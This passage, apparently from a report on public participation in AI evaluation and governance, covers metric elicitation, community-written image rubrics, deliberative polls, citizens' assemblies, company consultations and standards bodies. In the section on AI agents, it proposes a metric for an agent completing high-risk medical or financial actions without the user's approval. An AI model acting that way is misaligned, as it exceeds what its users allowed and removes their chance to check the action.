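The tool also let participants give each metric a numerical weight, but all eight combined criteria required the model to pass every part. Weights are hard to state. For example, a doctor may be sure that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm but not know whether it is 3 or 30 times worse.

Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) proposed metric elicitation, a way to infer such weights, in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*. A person sees the results of two classifiers, which are models that sort cases into two groups, and picks the better one. Software then chooses the next pair based on the answer.

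In the simplest version, the person's metric is a weighted sum, with a weight *a* between 0 and 1:

*score = a × healthy patients cleared + (1 − a) × cancer patients flagged*

Suppose the model gives a patient a probability *q* of having cancer. On average, flagging the patient adds *(1 − a)q* to the score, and clearing the patient adds *a(1 − q)*. Flagging is better when *q* is greater than *a*, so the best cut-off for the model's probabilities is *a*. Finding the cut-off the person prefers therefore also gives the weight.

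Take a doctor who considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a false alarm but cannot put a number on it. That corresponds to *a* = 0.2, since 0.8 is four times 0.2. The search begins with five cut-offs, spaced evenly from 0 to 100 percent. For 1,000 patients, 370 of whom have cancer, the results might look like this:

| Cut-off | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total harm, counting each missed cancer as four |
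|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 630 | 630 |
| 25% | 50 | 180 | 380 |
| 50% | 130 | 60 | 580 |
| 75% | 190 | 20 | 780 |
| 100% | 370 | 0 | 1,480 |

The doctor compares two rows at a time, without seeing the last column, and prefers a cut-off of 25 percent to both 0 and 50 percent. For a metric of this form, harm falls to a single low point and then rises as the cut-off increases, so the best cut-off must lie between 0 and 50 percent. The software discards the upper half of the range and starts the next round with cut-offs of 12.5, 25 and 37.5 percent. After five rounds, the remaining range is about 3 percentage points wide. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) notes that three comparisons per round are enough, so the doctor makes at most 15.

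Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method can work with substantially fewer comparisons, and that mistakes in choosing between nearly equal options cause only limited error. They tested the method with simulated answers. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried it with ten people, using a model for diagnosing breast cancer. All ten agreed that missed cancers were worse than false alarms, but none could confidently say how much worse. The researchers checked each person's inferred metric against 15 further choices. It predicted at least 87 percent of them for nine people and 73 percent for the tenth.

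These results are encouraging, but the study did not compare the method with any other, and its participants were all college graduates aged 25 to 28. The method also assumes that people trade errors at a constant rate, so its weighted sum cannot represent someone who would refuse any model that misses more than 20 cancers, however few false alarms it raises. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) extends the method to cover gaps between groups and how much accuracy a person would give up to reduce them.

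### When people's weights differ

The weights Ali and colleagues inferred varied widely. One participant's choices implied that a missed cancer was about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, while two others' implied that it was about 31 times as bad.

One solution is to average stakeholders' weights, as *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does, showing that this amounts to maximizing their average welfare. But the result depends on how the analyst puts people's preferences on a common scale. The average value of *a* among Ali and colleagues' ten participants is 0.155, which makes a missed cancer about 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Averaging the participants' ten ratios instead makes it 10.6 times as bad. The first average leads to a cut-off of 15.5 percent and the second to 8.6 percent, so a patient with a 12 percent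 chance of cancer would be flagged only under the second.

When several groups help set a metric's weights, somebody also has to choose how much each group counts, and that choice is political. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) multiplies each group's weights by a measure of its importance, such as population size or institutional priority. If patients want a cut-off of 5 percent and hospital managers want 35 percent, counting the groups equally gives 20 percent, while counting patients three times as much gives 12.5 percent.

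People could also set the cut-off by majority vote, which avoids the cycles that can occur when they vote on metrics. Among Ali and colleagues' participants, the median cut-off is about 13 percent, and a few people with extreme views could not move it far. Cycles can return when people have to settle several weights at once.

Any single answer can also hide disagreement. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) points out that tallies of pairwise choices are not enough to reveal it. For example, if half a group ranks three models A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if all six possible rankings are equally common, even though only the first group is split into two opposed camps. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) looked for clusters in people's preferences about metrics for a job-matching system.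 Publishing such clusters next to the average would make it harder to overlook a minority.

### Writing rubrics with communities

Some metrics depend on knowledge that a community shares. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, held hour-long online workshops with 10 blind and low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and 8 from neighboring Kerala. Each group discussed photographs and AI-generated images of two objects. The UK group discussed a guide cane and a braille notetaker (an electronic device for writing and reading braille). The Tamil Nadu group discussed the Pallanguzhi (a board game) and the Mridangam (a drum). The Kerala group discussed the Kasavu saree (a garment) and the Chundan Vallam (a racing boat).

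Participants said whether each image was fit to represent the object to the public, and why. The researchers turned the answers into rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, and an image had to meet every criterion to count as culturally appropriate. A guide cane, for instance, had to be a long stick with white sections and a tip, and could not look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane. All three communities cared about whether the object would work and whether people could tell it apart from similar objects.

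For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write its own rubrics. Its saree rubric was close to the community's, but its braille notetaker rubric required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its Mridangam rubric left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. A better-informed model might avoid such errors, but it could not determine a community's preferences. For example, braille notetakers can have a standard or a braille keyboard, and the blind participants preferred images with a braille keyboard because it represents tactile culture better.

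Johnson and colleagues then had GPT-4o apply the communities' rubrics to 50 new images of each object. A researcher who had led the relevant workshops scored the same images. The last column below gives the agreement a judge would achieve by rejecting every image.

| Object | Researcher accepted | AI judge accepted | Agreement | Agreement if the judge rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
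| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

The AI judge agreed with the researcher 78 to 88 percent of the time, but rejecting every image would have matched the researcher at least as often for every object except guide canes. About three-quarters of the braille notetaker images the judge accepted had failed the researcher's check. It judged colors well but shapes and materials poorly. It agreed with the researcher 98 percent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39 percent of the time on whether the braille cells were valid. A developer that relied on this judge could report progress on images that blind people would reject.

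### Learning a standard from ratings

A written rubric may lose some of a judgment by breaking it into parts. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) does not use one. It describes work with two disability organizations in Kenya, one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature, and with a US organization for little people. Each organization had already assembled a library of about 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to appear.

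The researchers used descriptions from each library to generate about 300 images, and a leader chosen by the community rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained a separate AI model, a "community scorer", to predict each leader's ratings. They had considered asking for choices between pairs, as in metric elicitation, but the leaders found it hard to compare images that failed in different ways.

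The researchers compared the scorers' rankings of new images with the leaders' using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite ones. The scorers reached 0.22 for the Kenyan group with vision impairments, 0.35 for the Kenyan group of short stature and 0.50 for the US group. They clearly outperformed the same model without the training. They also did better than the strongest ready-made metric, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

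The scorers were more useful as filters than those correlations might suggest. The untrained model let through 95 to 100 percent of the images that leaders had rated poor. The trained scorers let through 20 to 50 percent of them, while keeping 69 to 90 percent of the good ones. But a scorer gives no reasons, so a developer whose image gets a 2 does not learn what to fix, whereas a rubric can identify a specific fault, such as the cane's curved handle.

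### What automated scoring can miss

A model can reproduce expert labels well and still misrepresent the people it measures. In *When Youth Enter The Chat*, Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026) studied a system that uses GPT-5.1 to classify what students say in math lessons. They showed four eighth graders how the system had labeled their own conversations. The students accepted most of the labels but objected to some.

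One student, Ximena, had said "Math pisses me off" while working on a problem, and the model labeled the remark off-task. She replied that she had been talking about math, "but not in a good way". Another student, Diego, had suggested 28 as an answer, and the model labeled this a claim. He said it was only a guess and asked why there was no label for guessing.

Ximena and Diego were challenging the systematized concept, one of the four levels. The model had found 92 percent of off-task remarks in tests against expert labels. Raising that figure would not resolve Ximena's objection, because the experts' definition might also exclude her frustration. Four students are too few to establish how common such problems are, but they identified a gap that tests against expert labels would miss.

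### Who speaks for a group

These studies had few participants, and most were easy for researchers to reach. Luo and colleagues recruited through a university, and Johnson and colleagues through their own networks. Neither group claims its participants represent everyone affected. A larger random sample of the public would help with credit scoring, but it would include few people who use braille notetakers.

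Members of a community also disagree with each other. In Johnson and colleagues' workshops, participants were divided on a third of the images. The researchers left highly contested criteria out of the rubrics, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. They acknowledge that this can favor the dominant view. Leaving these criteria out also makes a rubric look more settled than the discussion was. They could have published the contested criteria separately, with the number of people on each side.

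*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* gives one community leader the final word, on the grounds that the leader has authority from the organization and built consensus with its members beforehand. This respects the community's choice of representative, but one rating per image cannot show how many members would disagree. The leader for the Kenyan group with vision impairments also gave some images different ratings when rating them again, with agreement of 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

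Researchers also influence the result. Johnson and colleagues chose the objects, selected the images and decided which remarks became criteria, although members of each community were on the team. For the community scorers, researchers removed the most offensive images to spare the leaders, so nobody knows how well the scorers handle such images. Keeping participants' original words next to each finished criterion would let outsiders check how much changed.

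### Comparing results across communities

A regulator who wants to know which communities an image model serves worst cannot learn this directly from community rubrics. In Johnson and colleagues' study, 40 percent of the guide cane images and none of the racing boat images met their rubrics, but the rubrics had different criteria and may have differed in strictness. A rubric with more criteria is also harder to pass, even if each criterion is equally easy to meet. If an image has an independent 90 percent chance of meeting each criterion, it has a 59 percent chance of passing a rubric with five criteria and a 35 percent chance of passing one with ten.

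Comparing developers within one community is safer, since every model is scored on the same rubric. Johnson and colleagues found that one OpenAI model failed on the Mridangam mostly by adding unusual decoration, while the other models had a wider range of faults. A regulator could ask how each developer ranks on each community's rubric without adding up scores across communities.

Covering thousands of communities this way would be slow and expensive. Johnson and colleagues suggest that developers could first ask community members to check a model-written rubric, and hold full workshops only where the rubric is badly wrong. That would save work, but people who start from a model's draft may not think of what it left out.

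### Who controls the finished measure

Taking part in the design of a metric gives people influence over its content, but not necessarily over its use.

| | Credit criteria | Image rubrics | Community scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the measure? | Individual participants, with researchers' help | Workshop participants, with researchers selecting the criteria | A community organization, through its leader |
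| Who gathers the evidence? | Researchers | Researchers and an AI judge | A trained AI model |
| Who sees it? | The participant and the researchers | The researchers and readers of their paper | Whoever runs the scorer |
| Who can act on it? | A lender, if it adopts the criteria | A developer, if it adopts the rubrics | A developer or deployer that uses the scorer as a filter |

In every column, a company decides whether to act. Johnson and colleagues describe their own workshops as consultation and warn that participants may see no improvement in the models. Bovens also distinguished consultation from accountability. A regulator could connect the two by requiring developers to publish their results on a community's rubric and explain the failures, and by giving the community the right to revise the rubric.

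## Deliberative polls, assemblies and company consultations

The workshops on canes, drums and sarees relied on what particular communities knew. Other questions concern nearly everyone, such as what an AI system may do without asking its user, or how fast developers should build stronger models. Pollsters often ask the public such questions. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national US polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 percent of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, which may account for part of the range. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another poll, in which 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. These polls show legislators that the public is uneasy, but not which standards people would choose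 after hearing the drawbacks of each.

In deliberative methods, participants get information and time to think before they answer. Organizers have used three such methods on AI: deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and online voting on statements.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. Its rationale, as set out in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, is that people who volunteer their views are rarely typical, while ordinary polls reach typical people who may not have thought about the subject. A deliberative poll tries to estimate what the whole public would think under good conditions. It usually runs like this:

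1. Organizers recruit a random sample of the population.
2. Everyone in the sample answers a survey.
3. Participants study a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which outside reviewers have checked for balance.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions for experts.
5. A panel of experts with different views answers the questions.
6. Participants answer the same survey again.
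7. A control group answers both surveys but receives no briefing and joins no discussion.

Suppose support for mandatory audits rises from 40 to 55 percent among participants. Over the same weeks, it rises from 41 to 46 percent in the control group, perhaps because of a scandal in the news. The estimated effect of the event is the difference between the two changes, 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. A slanted briefing would also produce a clear effect, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the briefing from that of the experts or the other participants because it measures the event as a whole.

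### Assemblies and votes on statements

A deliberative poll measures the percentage of participants who support each proposal, and participants never have to agree. The members of a citizens' assembly, also chosen at random, write recommendations together and vote on them. They can propose ideas the organizers never thought of, while participants in a deliberative poll can only respond to the proposals in the survey. But an assembly often has only a few dozen members, too few for a reliable estimate of what the whole population would think.

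Online voting on statements can include far more people. Participants agree or disagree with short statements and may add their own, usually without talking to each other. Software then sorts people into groups with similar voting patterns and looks for statements that every group supports, a method known as bridging. One formula multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

| | Group A (800 people) | Group B (200 people) | Everyone | Bridging score |
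|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Statement 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

Statement 1 has more supporters, but Statement 2 has the higher bridging score. Bridging protects the smaller group from being outvoted. It also favors statements too mild to divide anyone.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) shows that these methods can be combined. The team ran online dialogues, used bridging to find points of consensus, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 turn them into policy clauses. Experts and members of the public revised the draft before a final vote. The team wrote three policies for AI assistants, on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. It reported that the process took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people, and that 75 to 81 percent of the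 public supported the results. Any large developer could afford to repeat this. However, the high support is partly a product of the method, which selects for clauses that few people dislike.

### Deliberative polls about AI

Meta was an early sponsor. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a forum on how chatbots should deal with their users. The forum had 1,545 participants in separate national samples from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in control groups. According to Meta's summary, most participants accepted chatbots that draw on past conversations, and chatbots that seem human, as long as users know about it. Meta has since held more forums with Stanford, including one on AI wearables, such as smart glasses, that had 319 participants in the US (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

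In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on a law rather than a product. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* took its proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make or inform decisions about people, such as whether they get credit. Participants discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of developers and deployers. The national sample had 202 participants and a control group of 273, and the Colorado sample had 52 participants and a control group of 67.

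If half of a random sample supports a proposal, the 95 percent margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the national sample of 202 people and 14 points for the Colorado sample of 52. Participants' final answers would have to differ from the control group's by about 9 points nationally, and about 18 points in Colorado, to be statistically significant. Measuring how each participant's answers changed would narrow these margins. Even so, the poll is a better guide to national opinion than to opinion in Colorado, the state that had passed the law.

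The organizer was a university, so no legislature had commissioned the answers or promised to respond to them. Meanwhile, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had appointed his own policy group, which in March 2026 issued recommendations on implementing the law (KUNC, *AI policy group makes recommendations*, 2026).

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held its first Industry-Wide Forum, on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, for instance by making purchases. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were partners, and 503 people from the United States and India deliberated online. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, outside academics and nonprofits checked the briefing for balance, and some of them also answered participants' questions as experts.

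Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before finalizing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking about it rather than guessing from their location or language.

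A developer could turn the finding about approval into a metric:

*unapproved action rate = high-risk actions completed without approval ÷ all high-risk actions completed*

If an agent completed 200 medical and financial tasks in a test and skipped approval in 6 of them, its rate of skipped approvals would be 3 percent. The forum's findings support measuring this rate, but the developer or a regulator would still have to define high-risk actions and set a threshold.

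Neither Stanford's account nor Meta's names a product that a company changed as a result. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the findings underscored security, privacy and safeguards, areas the company already focused on. Stanford planned a second forum for 2026 with more companies. Repeating the exercise would be more informative if each company first reported what it had done about the previous findings.

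### A county assembly in Washington State

In spring 2026 Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked a civic assembly how the county government should use AI. It was the first US assembly of this kind on AI policy, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Over three weekends, randomly selected residents heard from experts, discussed what they valued and drafted proposals. The nonprofit Civic Genius, which ran the assembly, offered each resident $500, which makes it easier to attend for people who need childcare or would lose wages.

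Sources differ on how many people took part. The organizers planned for 40, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* still gives that number. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives 29. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* also gives 29, and puts each person's time at about 40 hours. The lower count seems more likely because New America reports "more than 1,000 hours of collective work", and 29 people working 40 hours each would total 1,160 hours, compared with 1,600 for 40 people. If so, more than a quarter of the planned seats were empty, and the people who took part may have differed from those who stayed away.

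The assembly considered more than 50 proposals and approved 35, on subjects including transparency, privacy, human oversight and environmental impact. Members of the county council said they would take the recommendations seriously and consider adopting them into law. In July the council formally recognized the assembly's work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). The recognition does not commit the council to any action, but residents can now compare the published recommendations with what the council does.

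The county is a deployer, so even full adoption would affect developers only indirectly. For example, the county could refuse to buy systems whose developers do not supply certain test results. One county is a small customer, but developers would find it harder to ignore many counties with similar rules.

### From public answers to model behavior

Two developers have gone further and used public input to write rules for a model.

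In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles. During training, a model compares possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and those choices shape its behavior. Anthropic's staff had written the existing list. For the experiment, about 1,000 Americans cast more than 38,000 votes on statements about how an AI should behave and added 1,127 statements of their own.

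To turn the votes into principles, the researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those with enough support across the groups that emerged from the voting, and merged similar ones. They then reworded the remaining statements as instructions for choosing between responses, which left 75 principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

The participants had split into two main groups, and the resulting document left out statements that divided them, such as those about giving priority to marginalized communities and putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Most participants could accept the document, but it gave no guidance on the questions where they most needed a decision. A developer still has to answer those questions, because a model will respond when users raise them.

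The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The first was less biased in some areas, according to *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* by Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale. She takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. One experiment supports a narrower claim, since principles from another sample might not have the same effect. Anthropic later added one of the project's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. But in January 2026 it published a new constitution, which a small internal team had written with input from outside experts and the model itself. Landemore objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to the model had no part in it.

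OpenAI started from its own Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In 2025 the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank four possible answers to prompts on contested subjects and explain their choices. It then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Where the two rankings differed, OpenAI looked for a change to the Spec that might explain or remove the difference, and staff decided whether to adopt it.

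OpenAI reported that participants mostly agreed with the Spec, and it adopted some changes but not others. Participants were fairly open to political content tailored to particular people, for example, but OpenAI kept its restrictions because of the risk of large-scale targeting. That may well have been the right decision, since people judging single answers cannot easily see the effect of millions of them. But the decision also means that public preferences counted only where the company found them acceptable. And because OpenAI chose the prompts, participants could not express disagreement on subjects the prompts did not cover.

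### Who holds the decision

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban programs, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", which uses eight rungs to distinguish empty participation from real power. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials try to win people over or "cure" them of their complaints. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), people can hear and be heard, but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), people negotiate with officials, hold most of the decision-making power, or run a program themselves.

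Arnstein treated surveys as a typical form of consultation. Placation goes a little further, because citizens get a formal role as advisers. The AI cases fall on these two rungs:

| | Industry-Wide Forum | Snohomish assembly | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's Model Spec survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | Stanford and the companies | The county | Anthropic and its partner, though participants could add statements | OpenAI |
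| Who gathers the answers? | Stanford | Civic Genius | Anthropic and its partner | OpenAI |
| Who sees them? | The companies and the public | The council and the public | Anthropic and the public | OpenAI and, in summary, the public |
| Who can act on them? | Each company | The county council | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Arnstein's rung | Consultation | Placation | Consultation | Consultation |

Collective Constitutional AI is the hardest to classify. The public's principles determined how one experimental model was trained, but Anthropic alone decided which of those principles to use in its products.

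A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder is not always better. People who know little about a subject might prefer to advise rather than decide, and Arnstein admitted that the ladder simplifies. The ladder ranks processes by how much power participants have, not by quality, so a careful deliberative poll with a control group can sit on the same rung as a suggestion box if the sponsor is free to ignore both.

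A sponsor could give participants more power without giving up every decision. For example, a developer might promise in advance either to adopt any safeguard that 70 percent of participants support after deliberation or to publish its reasons for refusing within 90 days.

### The dispute over company-run deliberation

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It compares each project's purpose, design and results with the broader aims of deliberative democracy. Those aims include letting the public influence which questions are discussed, and company projects are weak on this point. For instance, the organizers of a forum on agents may ask participants which safeguards they want without asking whether companies should release agents at all.

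A related charge is "citizenwashing", in which an organization appears to act for a representative group of people without seriously considering their input. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) make this charge against two panels they observed, the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds and the Belgian government's 2024 panel on AI. They argue that the organizers' framing and procedures steered participants toward existing EU policy, which technology companies had lobbied to influence, and that the panels then made that policy appear to have public support.

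Petit and Oleart accept that agreement between a panel and official policy is not a problem in itself. However, observation alone cannot distinguish steered agreement from genuine agreement. Organizers could test for steering by giving half the participants a briefing written by the policy's critics. If the two halves reached similar conclusions, the charge of steering would be much weaker. The same test would work for a company forum, where the suspicion is stronger because the sponsor sells the product under discussion.

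Companies have practical reasons to consult the public. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* lists the expected benefits as products that better fit what users want, more trust and legitimacy, and closer relations between companies that may later write common standards. DoorDash and Microsoft gave similar reasons for joining. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* notes that companies are already deploying agents, so somebody is settling these questions by default. Waiting for a legislature could leave the public with no say during the years when products take shape.

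*Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) calls the companies' early projects "clearly imperfect" but sees them as a way for organizations to learn how to run such processes, and proposes a common framework for judging their progress. Seeing the projects as a way to learn is fair for those from 2023, but it becomes less convincing with each new round in which the sponsor remains just as free to ignore the results.

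The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A well-run forum can show a company what people want, which is all that product fit requires. Legitimacy requires some reason to think the company would have acted differently if people had answered differently. In Bovens's terms, these forums consult the public before a decision, but none obliges the company to explain itself afterward.

### Landemore's proposal for an assembly on the pace of AI

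In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said developers should moderate the pace of frontier AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue that the companies cannot simply agree to this, because each fears its rivals will race ahead and the US and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. With made-up numbers, a company's payoffs might look like this:

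| | Rival keeps to the pace | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps to the pace | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 3 |

If the company thinks its rival will keep to the pace with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from keeping to it too and 3 from racing. It should therefore keep to the pace only if *p* is above 75 percent. It doesn't have to be forced to do so, but it needs a reason to be that confident in its rival.

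Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires verification and a witness everyone finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would help with verification. But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators who work for the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

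The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and no assurance would change that. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. Someone who thinks the danger is small will not accept those numbers. Hendrix notes that President Trump told reporters "whoever wins AI, wins", and his administration has rejected calls for a slowdown.

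Another doubt is whether participants could judge if a company has kept to an agreed pace, which may require technical knowledge and access to secrets. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* describes assemblies as well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterward whether institutions acted legitimately. It describes them as badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which takes speed and expertise and may involve dangerous information. Under its proposal, officials would handle emergencies within limits that an assembly had set beforehand.

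Under that division, an assembly might decide which dangerous capabilities should trigger a pause, and evaluators would test for them. The assembly could later question the companies about what they did. This would make it nearly a forum in Bovens's sense, which none of the consultations so far has been.

The assembly's mandate is harder to defend. Petit and Oleart cite the political philosopher Cristina Lafont, who objects that assemblies ask everyone else to defer blindly to a few people chosen by lot. She writes, "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." The problem grows with scale. A few hundred people could resemble the world's population in age, sex and nationality, but billions of others would have no part in choosing them and no way to remove them.

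Landemore had addressed some of this a month earlier, in a plan for a global constitution for AI. The plan has three stages: a quick consultation through the companies' own chatbots, then online deliberation between people, and finally local and national assemblies leading to a global one, with referendums where possible. Referendums would answer part of Lafont's objection, because everyone could vote on what a small group had written, but they would take years. Landemore concedes that the first stage would have limited legitimacy and that chatbots can distort public opinion when they summarize it. She replies that many constitutions now regarded as legitimate at first excluded women, and that later generations corrected them. But those constitutions came with courts and legislatures through which people could demand the correction.

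An assembly could also get its mandate from an existing institution. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* lists both an independent global assembly and a citizens' review of international AI summits and scientific reports as options. The review would have a more modest role, but it would address governments that had already agreed to meet.

Enforcement remains the weakest part of the plan. Landemore compares the proposed constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite, so a state that violates it damages its reputation. She suggests that countries or companies that refuse to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or to supplies of chips. However, only governments and companies could impose those penalties, and they are the ones the plan is meant to restrain.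 Landemore acknowledges that many signatories of the declaration violate it daily. The declaration also took decades to gain its influence, while an agreement on pace would have to hold from the start.

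## Standards, common benchmarks and public scorecards

A rubric written by one community, or a safeguard chosen by one forum, affects only the companies that adopt it. Regulators and buyers need a shared metric to compare many developers. Standards bodies set common rules through committees and votes. Consortia build tests that many developers can run. Outside researchers publish scorecards that grade companies whether or not they want it.

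### How a formal standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards on information technology, including AI. Their voting members are national standards bodies, one per country. A company, university or charity that wants to influence the standards usually works through its national body, which nominates experts to the groups that draft them.

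Countries that commit to taking part in a committee are its P-members. Under the rules in ISO/IEC (2026), a standard normally goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start, usually over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting in favor, and at least four or five that commit experts |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Consensus in the group |
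| Committee | National bodies comment, for 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Consensus among P-members, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text over six weeks | The same two thresholds |

ISO and IEC then publish the text. They cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

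Suppose 30 countries vote at the enquiry stage, all of them P-members, with 21 in favor and 9 against. The draft fails because 30 percent of the votes are negative, and the limit is a quarter. If two of the nine opponents gave no technical reasons, the rules exclude their votes. That leaves 21 in favor and 7 against, exactly a quarter, and the draft passes. A country that thinks a fairness standard protects the wrong people therefore has to state its objection as a technical comment on the text for its vote to count.

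"Consensus" in these rules means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide, case by case, which interests are concerned and whether opposition counts as sustained. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but if that fails, they can record it and carry on. The opponents can appeal.

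Associations can also take part as liaison organizations if two-thirds of the P-members voting agree. Depending on the type of liaison, they may comment on drafts, send experts or propose new standards, but they cannot vote. They must be nonprofit and multinational, so a group representing people refused loans in one city would have to go through its national body.

### The European standards for the AI Act

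The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asked the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, both private bodies, to write them. Their joint committee, JTC 21, has worked on AI since 2021. If the Commission accepts a finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers.

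The first standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a developer uses to govern, document and control its work over a system's life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other subjects are meant to follow. EN 18286 makes developers' procedures more alike, but two developers could follow it and still report different measures of fairness.

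The work was originally due in April 2025 and is now due in August 2026, according to a presentation by the Council of the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two standards bodies approved in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed the public enquiry could skip the final vote. Comments made during the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, so the first version could gain legal effect with a serious fault that an advocacy group had already pointed out. EN 18286 did have a formal approval vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

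### Who sits on the European committee

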